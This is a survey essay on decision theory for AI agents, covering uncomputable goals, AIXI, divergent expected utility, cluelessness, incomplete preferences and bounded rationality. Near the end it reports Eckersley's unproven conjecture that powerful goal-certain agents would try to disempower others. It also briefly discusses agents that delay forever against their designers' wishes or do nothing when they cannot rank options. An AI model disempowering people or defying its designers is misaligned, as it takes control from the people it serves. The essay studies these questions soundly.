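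Yang and colleagues study goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express goals such as "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the exit". They prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such a goal with high probability, after a number of trials fixed in advance, only if some finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the goal. In a 2023 paper, they prove that every computable objective allows this kind of guarantee, though some objectives that are not computable may allow it too.

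A designer who knows something about the environment can do better. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives the learner one additional number, the ε-recurrence time. This is roughly how long the agent must act before its behaviour so far reveals, with probability at least 1 − ε, which situations it will keep returning to forever. The algorithm then learns a nearly best policy, and the samples it needs grow only polynomially with the recurrence time, the size of the environment and the accuracy required. Knowing the smallest nonzero probability in the environment also helps, because it puts an upper limit on the recurrence time. For example, if the designer knows that the right lever works at least once in a thousand pulls on average, the algorithm can learn a nearly best policy for the gate.

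Another option is to discount, so that pressing the button on day t has utility 10 × 0.99ᵗ and never pressing it has utility 0. A program can compute this utility, but it represents a different goal. Suppose the agent can choose between a single 50% chance of pressing the button tomorrow and a guaranteed press in 100 days. With discounting, the expected utility is about 4.95 for the gamble and 3.66 for the guaranteed press, so the agent gambles. If its only goal were for the button to be pressed at some time, it would wait. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no robust translation of general temporal-logic goals into discounted rewards preserves the best policies. Le and colleagues showed in 2024 that a translation into average reward per step is possible.

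### No best day to press

In the original example, pressing has the same utility on every day. Suppose instead that pressing on day t has utility 10 − 1/t, while never pressing still has utility −10. Pressing on the first day gives 9, on the tenth day 9.9 and on the hundredth 9.99. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day is better, so no policy is best. But an agent that always waits for the next day for this reason never presses and ends up with −10.

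The problem comes from the drop in utility when the button is never pressed. If never pressing had utility 10, the utility function would be continuous and a program could compute it, because after n zeros the utility must lie within 1/n of 10. Never pressing would then be the best policy. In general, a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous and each step has finitely many possible actions and observations. Continuity isn't necessary, though, because the original button goal has a discontinuous utility function and pressing today is still a best policy.

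An agent could also settle for a policy that is nearly best. If it tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, it can press on day 100. But someone has to choose the tolerance, because the utility function doesn't specify it.

### Numbers for events instead of worlds

Demski would keep goals like the button and drop the requirement that utility be a function of worlds. He draws on a version of expected utility theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put into axioms. In this theory, an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I press the button this week". The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true.

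Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the central rule. If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The proposition that someone goes for a swim with friends includes the possibilities that she gets cramp and that she doesn't. If swimming without cramp has utility 10, swimming with cramp has utility −20, and she gets cramp on 5% of her swims, the swim has utility 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. The −20 is itself an average over drowning and getting safely ashore, and each of those possibilities divides further. Under Bolker's axioms, this division can always continue. No proposition describes a complete world, so the theory doesn't require utilities for complete worlds.

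The axioms require a complete ranking of the propositions, a form of continuity, and an averaging condition, by which "A or B" ranks between A and B when one of them is better than the other. A further condition, impartiality, ensures that different comparisons between propositions yield consistent results about which are equally probable. The theory doesn't use the independence axiom, because it doesn't ask the agent to compare lotteries with made-up probabilities. But the preferences reveal less about the agent, because different pairs of probability and utility functions can represent the same ranking and may assign different probabilities to some propositions.

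An agent of this kind can pursue the button goal with simple arithmetic. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected utility is then 0. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), so the expected utility is about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. The agent never has to evaluate an infinite string. Since pressing has utility 10, it would in fact press at once.

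The theory gives the agent beliefs about its own future acts, which is controversial. Broome illustrates the objection with twins who think alike and must separately choose to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets 0. Suppose each expects the other to make the same choice as herself with probability 0.9. Then "I act nicely" has utility 4.5 and "I act nastily" only 1.6. But acting nicely doesn't cause the other twin to do so, and each twin gains by being nasty whatever the other does. Critics conclude that the theory confuses evidence with causes. Broome responds by using the theory to judge how good a prospect is, and not directly to decide what to do. This response is of limited use to Demski, who needs the theory to guide action.

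### Logical induction and endless delay

Keeping all one's expectations consistent can take an enormous amount of calculation, so Demski's preferred version relaxes this requirement. Logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices at which others may bet, and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski proposes treating utility similarly. The agent keeps a running estimate of how well things will go and revises it as it thinks. These estimates only have to be hard to exploit and don't have to come from an underlying utility function.

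In the original button example, such an agent presses as soon as it has any doubt that it will press later. Demski admits, however, that the agent may wait forever when waiting brings a real benefit. If the payoff for pressing on day t is 10 − 1/t, for example, the agent can press on day 10 for 9.9 or plan to press the next day for about 9.909. Waiting has the higher expected utility unless the agent sees more than about a 1 in 2,200 chance that it will never press after waiting. An agent that is confident enough that it will press later will therefore wait, and if its confidence grows quickly enough, it will wait every day.

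Logical induction does not rule out this mistake, because it doesn't guarantee that beliefs about uncomputable matters, such as whether a program will ever stop, eventually become correct. The agent can go on believing that it will press the button some day without ever contradicting itself, because no single day proves it wrong. Demski notes that the designers of such a system might well object to its behaviour, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

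In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She would rather understand agents with computable ones well before generalising, and thinks researchers are far from that. She agrees that defining a utility function in terms of fundamental physics is a problem, since an agent would have to rewrite its goals whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she objects that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how observations change their utilities. She says her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes in an agent's physical theory while keeping a utility function, although it has its own restrictions.

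She also gives a counterexample to the claim that expectations are easier to compute than utilities. Suppose someone picks a program at random by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. The agent can easily calculate the probability of any finite run of days by listing the programs short enough to matter and running each for that many steps. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The expected utility is therefore uncomputable, even though the agent's beliefs about each day are computable.

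Kosoy's example shows that assigning numbers to events does not by itself make a goal manageable. The calculation in the button example was simple because the agent's beliefs followed a convenient formula. In Kosoy's example, a program can still approximate the expected utility from below by running more and more programs and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped, but it can't determine how far its estimate is from the true value. Logical induction would supply a guess, at the risk of endless delay. In a later comment, Demski acknowledged that he had combined several points into one contrast. Someone can accept his case for starting from propositions and still insist that the agent's goals be computable.

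### Computing a utility function from preferences

*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, by Josiah Lopez-Wild, identifies a condition on preferences under which a program can compute the utility function that represents them. The condition concerns simple lotteries, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and probabilities that are fractions. For each simple lottery, one program must list, bit by bit, everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another must list everything the agent ranks strictly below it. Both sets must also be open, meaning that if an option belongs to one, so do all sufficiently similar options. Lopez-Wild calls such preferences computable continuous.

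Lopez-Wild's main theorem is that if an agent's preferences are computable continuous and satisfy the usual axioms, then a computable utility function represents them. As in the classical proof, an outcome's utility comes from comparing it with mixtures of a bad lottery, worth 0, and a good one, worth 1. If the agent ranks the outcome above a mixture with a 49% chance of the good lottery and below one with a 51% chance, its utility lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Finer mixtures can make this range as narrow as desired. The classical proof establishes only that there is some mixture the agent considers exactly as good as the outcome. Lopez-Wild's method doesn't need to find that mixture, which is important because the listing programs can confirm a strict preference but not indifference.

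The button preferences fail the condition. Never pressing is worse than a coin toss between pressing and never pressing, but first pressing after a million days is better than that coin toss. These two worlds are identical for the first million days, and the same is true for any other delay, so the set of options worse than the coin toss is not open.

As a partial converse, if the outcomes form a computably compact set, then every computable utility function gives rise to computable continuous preferences. Roughly, a set is computably compact if, given any infinite list of simple regions that together cover the set, a program can find a finite part of the list that already covers it. The numbers from 0 to 1 are an example. Whether the result holds without this condition is an open question.

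These theorems, like Bolker's axioms, assume completeness, so they do not help someone who finds two lives or two values impossible to compare. A program that looks for a strict preference between two such options would run forever. It would also run forever if the agent were indifferent between them, so an observer could not tell incomparability from indifference. The theorems also do not account for how long the computation takes. Lopez-Wild leaves the search for efficient methods to later work.

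### Universal agents and hypotheses that stop predicting

Computability matters especially for AIXI, a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories. The paper requires this function to be continuous so that a best policy exists, which excludes both versions of the button goal.

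Some of AIXI's hypotheses eventually stop making predictions. A program might print ten observations and then run forever without printing another. No method can exclude all such programs, so AIXI has to include them. The probabilities such a hypothesis assigns to the next observation add up to less than 1. After some history, for example, it might assign 0.5 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other possible observation, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

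One can read the missing 0.2 as the chance that the interaction ends there, which amounts to the agent's death. The designer must then assign utilities to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to read the 0.2 as ignorance, meaning that something will happen next but the hypothesis doesn't predict what. The hypothesis then represents a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that each allocate the missing 0.2 differently. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

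The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, because the rewards are likely to end soon. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since the example has no smaller reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

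If the lowest possible reward is 0 instead, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation and death both give a reward of 0. If all rewards are negative, an agent on the death reading has reason to seek its own death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which deals with several learning agents at once, extends the death reading to the agent's own policy, so that the agent ceases to exist if its policy fails to produce an action.

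The readings also differ in how well a program can approximate the expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter prove that on the ignorance reading, if the utility is continuous and never negative, and both the utility and the probabilities are approximable from below, then so are the expected utility of a policy and the value of the best policy. On the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. As a program runs the hypotheses for longer, it assigns more probability to the interaction continuing. This can only raise the estimate if all rewards are positive, but negative rewards can lower it.

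The practical advantage is modest. A program can already approximate AIXI to within any fixed margin using estimates that may move both up and down as they converge, and one-sided estimates don't improve on that result. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An agent might instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, although Wyeth and Hutter know of no obviously correct way to do this.

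### When expected utility has no value

Expected utility may not exist for an agent with beliefs as broad as AIXI's. The St Petersburg gamble is a familiar example with simpler beliefs. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. Each possible n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and so adds 1 to the expected payoff, and the sum over all n is infinite.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that something similar happens to any agent that takes every computable environment seriously. The agent's probability for the environment generated by program n may shrink as n grows, but it must stay above some computable positive number, such as 2⁻ⁿ. Now let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. Whatever computable function one picks, B(n) exceeds it infinitely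 often. If the agent's utility is computable and has no upper or lower limit, some environments use these numbers to produce utilities so large that they outweigh their small probabilities. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility then have a size of at least 1, and the sum does not converge. With a bounded utility it always converges.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and to some utilities that no program can compute. Suppose an agent watches a lamp, and its utility is the number of days before the lamp first lights, or 0 if it never does. A short program can generate an enormous number N and light the lamp on day N, whatever the agent does. Environments like this make the expected utility of every policy infinite, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The lamp utility is discontinuous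 at endless darkness, like the button utility. If the agent has finitely many possible observations at each step, a computable utility cannot cause this problem. Some finite number of steps fixes it to within 1, and since those steps can go in only finitely many ways, it has an upper and a lower limit.

Bounding the utility is the simplest remedy that de Blanc considers, but it also affects ordinary choices. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 100), which never reaches 1. The agent would then rather save 10,000 people for certain than take a 98% chance of saving a million. A higher limit would only shift such choices to larger numbers. The agent could also consider fewer environments, though someone would have to decide which to leave out. De Blanc also suggests that utility need not depend only on what the agent perceives, since people care about their families and not just about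 their perceptions of them. The expected utility might then be finite, depending on the function.

An uncomputable utility function can have no upper limit and still have a finite expected value. One example assigns each sequence of observations a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that prints it. A high utility then requires a long program, and long programs have low probability.

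Decision theorists have looked for ways to keep unbounded utilities. Broome explains that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory allows them because it doesn't let anyone build a St Petersburg gamble by attaching chosen probabilities to ever better prospects. But the theory requires every proposition's probability times its utility to be finite, so an agent with de Blanc's beliefs and the lamp utility would violate its axioms. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes rankings that compare such gambles without giving them numbers, and proposes a method that gives them infinite values. Under this method, the St Petersburg gamble is worth log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, and a probability p of playing it is worth p times as much. The method distinguishes between gambles that ordinary expected utility treats as equally good. But it also ranks any positive chance of winning ω above playing the St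 Petersburg gamble for certain, which violates the continuity axiom.

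## Ranking options whose consequences are unknown

An agent may have no well-founded probabilities for the outcomes of its actions, even when every outcome has a finite utility that is easy to compute. Philosophers call this cluelessness. They disagree about whether the agent should settle on probabilities anyway or accept that some of its options have no ranking.

### The argument from cluelessness

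The philosopher James Lenman gave the best-known version of the argument in 2000, as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set it out premise by premise. Some actions, such as killing someone or having a child, affect who will exist. Their effects include everything those people and their descendants do, which nobody can trace. Many trivial actions have equally far-reaching effects because they help cause such actions. The foreseeable consequences of most actions are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. Lenman's test case is Hitler, who started the Holocaust and so changed who was later born on an enormous scale.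 If consequentialism were true, we could hardly tell whether he acted wrongly, but we plainly can, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts much of this about actual consequences. Suppose a man stops to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both reach every place at a slightly different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the change in timing almost certainly means a different child is born, who goes on to do different things.

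Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people affected grows from one generation to the next. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each of n independent effects adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, the total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of n, reaching about 80 units after 10,000 effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman has better actual consequences than walking past.

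The man can still compare the two options by expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If he gives both stories the same probability, they cancel out in the comparison, and helping has the higher expected value because she crosses safely.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if we divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Statisticians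 make a similar assumption when they interpret medical trials, and the stories about the dictator match each other exactly. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction.

Other philosophers question how much Lenman's argument would prove even if its premises were true. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, thinks it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe in one. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, distinguishes what matters from whether anyone can keep track of it. These replies may save consequentialism as a view about what matters, but they don't help an agent choose. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks a worse problem is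 that comparing actual consequences presupposes a fact about what would have followed from an act nobody performed. One repair he considers is to use probabilities, as Greaves does.

### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks the man at the crossing faces only simple cluelessness, which expected value can handle. In what she calls complex cases, an agent has some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than the other's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

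Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly for the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population, since these children may have children of their own and a fall in child mortality changes how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect on population may matter more than the benefit to the children saved. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so Greaves sees no basis for giving the two conclusions equal probability.

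Many ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to war or have a child, have the same structure. Greaves observes that most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed, and she leaves open whether donors' unease is a mistake or has some other source. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

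A defender of standard decision theory can say that a rational agent settles on a probability, by whatever means, and then maximises expected utility. One can instead represent the agent's beliefs by a credal set, as Wyeth and Hutter do for hypotheses that stop making predictions. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue for credal sets on the grounds that any precise probability for the remote effects of a donation would be arbitrary and that many different probabilities are compatible with the evidence.

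### One life now and a thousand later

Suppose an act saves one life now and later either saves 1,000 lives, with probability p, or costs 1,000. Doing nothing has a value of 0. The expected value of the act, counted in lives, is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999.

This is +1 if p is 0.5, so the agent should act, but −1 if p is 0.499, so it should do nothing. An agent that uses a single best guess for p always gets an answer, but here the answer depends on the third decimal place of a number for which it has hardly any evidence.

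Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The expected value of acting then lies between −19 and +21. Kollin and colleagues count one option as at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the credal set. By that standard, neither acting nor doing nothing is at least as good as the other.

This doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If they were, any improvement to the act would make it the better option. But if the act saves one more life now, its value lies between −18 and +22, which still includes zero. The act must save at least 20 people now to be at least as good as doing nothing for every p in the range.

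The agent still has to choose, so it needs a decision rule. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the axioms for a cautious rule that judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Here the act scores −19 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. It would do the same if the act saved 19 people now, since the worst case would still be −1. The rule favours whichever option has the better-understood consequences, and here that is doing nothing only because we assumed its value is known.

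Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option is better under every distribution. Kollin and colleagues also rule out an option if another is never worse and sometimes better. Both acting and doing nothing are therefore permissible. Kollin and colleagues defend maximality by arguing that a stricter rule would forbid options that are no worse than any other. Greaves finds this kind of rule too relaxed to explain why such choices are uncomfortable, because it lets the agent simply pick, as people do between equally good options without agonising.

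A much stricter rule would permit an option only if no other option is better under any distribution in the set. This forbids both acting and doing nothing, so it doesn't help an agent that must do one of them. Greaves thinks a third rule captures the discomfort best. Under this rule, an option is definitely permissible if it is best under every distribution and definitely forbidden if it is best under none. If it is best under some but not others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. This is the case for both acting and doing nothing, so the guidance the agent is looking for does not exist.

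Greaves's rule and maximality give different verdicts when the agent has a third option. Suppose an opposite act would save a different person now, then later cost 1,000 lives if the first act would save them and save 1,000 if the first act would cost them. Its expected value is 1,001 − 2,000p. The expected values of the two acts add up to 2, so at least one of them is always 1 or more. Doing nothing is therefore never the best option, and Greaves's rule forbids it. Maximality permits it, because neither act is better than doing nothing for every p.

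If the agent performs both acts, their later effects cancel and it saves two people for certain. But if it learns of the second act only after deciding about the first, it declines both under the worst-case rule and may decline both under maximality. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets in 2010 to argue that rational beliefs must be precise. His argument has less force against an agent that knows both offers are coming, since it can compare whole plans and see that accepting both is better than declining both for every p. It then has to stick to its plan when the second offer arrives.

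### Setting the unclear effects aside

Kollin and colleagues propose a different response, which they call bracketing. The agent sets aside the effects it is clueless about and decides based on the rest, so in the example above it would save the one life.

Their own example is a choice between donating to bed nets, which is worth 10 to one child, and granting another child's wish, which is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, and the total expected value is 6. If the donor pays for nets, the chance lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and the total lies between −60 and 15. Maximality permits either donation. When the donor sets future generations aside, the nets win by 10 to 1. (With exactly these numbers, the nets never make future generations better off. If the range starts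 at 0.2 instead, their effect on the future is truly unclear, and the total for the nets runs from −60 to 30.)

In one version of bracketing, the agent ignores each beneficiary for whom it cannot tell which option is better and compares the options for the rest. This can lead it to prefer an option that turns out worse in every possible state of the world. Kollin and colleagues therefore favour a second version, in which the agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which it can compare the options. Both versions can produce circular rankings, and both depend on what counts as a beneficiary, which is awkward when the agent's choice determines who will be born. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future.

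### Preferences represented by a set of utilities

An agent may be unable to rank its options because its values are vague, even if it knows all the probabilities. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and showed that, under suitable continuity conditions, there is still a utility function that gives higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But this function also ranks lotteries that the agent does not, so nobody can recover the agent's preferences from it.

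Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. If the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. A single function is enough when the preferences are complete.

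The would-be emigrant must choose between political freedom and material security. Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security, while leaving scores 2 and 10. She is willing to give freedom any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on security. At a weight of 0.3, staying is worth 4.4 and leaving is worth 7.6. At 0.7 these values are reversed, so she ranks neither option above the other. If a better job at home raises her security there from 2 to 3, staying improves under every weight but is still unranked against leaving. A utility function of Aumann's kind might fix the weight at 0.6 and rank staying above leaving, although nothing in her preferences supports that number.

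### The money pump

The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can give something up for no benefit. Suppose the agent from the earlier example plans to perform the improved act, which saves two people now. Someone offers to let it do nothing instead. The two options are unranked, so it may accept. Someone then offers it the original act, which saves only one person now and has the same later effects as the improved act. This is also unranked against doing nothing, so it may accept again. It now saves one fewer person and has gained nothing in return. If its preferences were complete and transitive, it could not rank each new option at least as high as the one it replaced, because it would then have to rank the original act at least as high as the improved act, which it prefers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends an argument of this kind in *Money-Pump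 Arguments* (2022).

The agent can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. For example, after giving up the improved act, it would refuse the original one. Defenders of the argument reply that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, a principle called decision-tree separability. The protective policy violates this principle, since two agents with identical prospects may choose differently because one of them turned down an option earlier. People who accept incomplete preferences can reject the principle, which seems less secure than the observation that some values cannot be compared.

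An agent that foresees both offers still cannot predict how it will respond to the second, because it may permissibly accept or refuse. To avoid the money pump, it must also adopt a plan and keep to it, or remember what it has turned down. An agent that can do neither therefore has a stronger reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

Even then, the argument shows only that filling the gaps would prevent a certain kind of loss. It gives no evidence about whether p is 0.499 or 0.501, or about how much security a given amount of freedom is worth. A designer who picks numbers to make an agent's choices consistent may still end up with an agent that chooses badly.

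### Small worlds and missing outcomes

In the cases so far, the agent has had a complete list of possible outcomes and has lacked only their probabilities or values. Expected utility theory assumes such a list. The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, illustrated this assumption with a cook making an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts give six outcomes to evaluate.

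Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. It leaves out the guest who may be allergic to eggs, which is harmless as long as including her would not change the choice. Savage thought it ridiculous to require people to plan their whole lives in such a table, and believed they could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, concludes that using expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, or small worlds, and that concerns about their goals may be less urgent there. This holds only while a system stays within such an application. If an agent can write software and send messages to strangers, its designers cannot be sure they have listed everything it might cause.

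Bayes' rule, the usual method for revising beliefs, shifts probability between possibilities that the agent has already considered, so it does not help when one is missing from the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding new possibilities, called reverse Bayesianism. The agent gives the new possibility some probability and reduces the others in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. For example, a commuter thinks her train will be on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. She then hears that a strike could cancel it, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities become 0.72 and 0.18, so being on time is still four times as likely as being late.

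The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because a party would also explain what he saw. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio of those two probabilities the same.

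A rule for revising beliefs after a discovery also leaves open how to act before it. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to agents who know that their list may be incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a similar approach for an agent that learns what causes what. The agent gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something it could not have foreseen, and assigns all such discoveries a single value v*. The value of the action is then

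V(a) = ξ(a)v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its expected value if nothing unforeseen happens).

Suppose a doctor can prescribe a familiar drug with an expected benefit of 6 and a 1% chance of an unforeseen effect, or a new drug with an expected benefit of 7 and a 10% chance of one. If v*, the value assigned to an unforeseen effect, is −10, the familiar drug is worth 5.84 and the new one 5.3. If v* is +10, they are worth 6.04 and 7.3. The familiar drug is better whenever v* is below −4. The formula makes the doctor's attitude to surprises explicit, and a low v* favors well-tested actions. But the doctor cannot calculate v* from the effects, because nobody has thought of them. If the doctor can say only that v* lies between −10 and +10, maximality permits either drug.

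One could set v* equal to the action's ordinary expected value by assuming that good and bad surprises balance. This extends the principle of indifference to outcomes that nobody has described, and it is less justified here than in the story of the dictator, where each possibility had an exact counterpart. The outcomes that people think of are not a random sample. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons, for example, had ruled out the dangers they knew about, so any remaining harm had to be of a kind they had not considered. Discovering such a harm also gives an agent evidence about what else it may have missed, though how much it should infer is often unclear.

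If these gaps affect every action, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including people in the far future, may have no grounds for preferring one action over another. One reply is that people handle missing possibilities well enough in daily life. A doctor, for example, has trial results for similar drugs and can often show that no plausible value of v* would change the prescription. But nobody has comparable evidence about the effects of a donation over the next thousand years. Another reply is that the agent has to choose anyway, so it may as well follow its best guess. Maximality permits this, but having to choose does not show that the chosen option is better.

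### Uncertain rankings for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not rank every pair of outcomes. His argument applies even when consequences are known. It starts from theorems about populations of different sizes and levels of welfare, in which conditions that each seem compelling lead to a circular ranking when combined, such as one where B is better than A, C is better than B and A is better than C. A system that ranks every pair of outcomes must violate at least one of the conditions.

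A system could instead leave some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two open in each such circle, because if it settled all but one, transitivity would settle the last. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. With four conditions, at least one must have a 25% or higher chance of being violated.

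Eckersley lists several things a system could do when it cannot rank its options, including asking a person, choosing at random and doing nothing. He thinks none of them is ideal, but some are workable, depending on the application. For example, a triage system that does nothing until a doctor answers may leave a patient untreated.

He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others, whereas agents that are uncertain of their goals would not, unless the others threatened a wide range of goals. He proves neither conjecture, and the second is doubtful for an agent that assigns probabilities to several utility functions on a common scale, because it can average them into one and pursue that as single-mindedly as any other.

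## Rational choice with limited computation

An agent may have a precise utility function and a probability for every outcome, and still lack the time to calculate expected utilities before it must act. Chess players often face this problem. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for standards of rational choice that an agent with limited computing power and time could meet. A useful first step is to separate the standard for judging a choice from the method of making it.

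### Criterion and procedure

A criterion determines which act is best, while a procedure is the steps an agent takes to choose. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* presents expected utility only as a criterion, which theorists use to assess the choices a procedure leads to. The two can differ greatly. In Nim, a player following the winning rule writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. She never considers what her move will lead to, yet she plays at least as well as anyone who does.

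Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered the principle of utility as a standard rather than a strict procedure. Applying the principle directly may even reduce utility. Suppose an ambulance crew wants to maximise a stroke patient's chance of recovery. Comparing every hospital in the region would lead to a better choice and add one percentage point to that chance, but it would take ten minutes, and the delay would subtract three. The crew does better by routinely driving to the nearest stroke unit. So a designer can keep an exact utility function as the criterion and build an agent that follows rules without ever evaluating that function.

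Rule consequentialism goes further by making rules part of the criterion of rightness. It holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them. An act consequentialist may recommend the same rules, but only as a procedure for making decisions. The two disagree about a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction and harms nobody. The act consequentialist can say that she did the right thing, though her habit of ignoring red lights is bad, while the rule consequentialist says that she acted wrongly.

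Following a rule takes little computation once someone has found a good one. Stenseke notes that an agent with a stored response to every situation could act almost instantly, but only if it recognised each situation correctly and the stored response was appropriate every time. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy to apply in a self-driving car, where it mostly means avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm children in countless ways, and its designers would have to anticipate them. (The robot could also obey the rule by doing nothing at all.)

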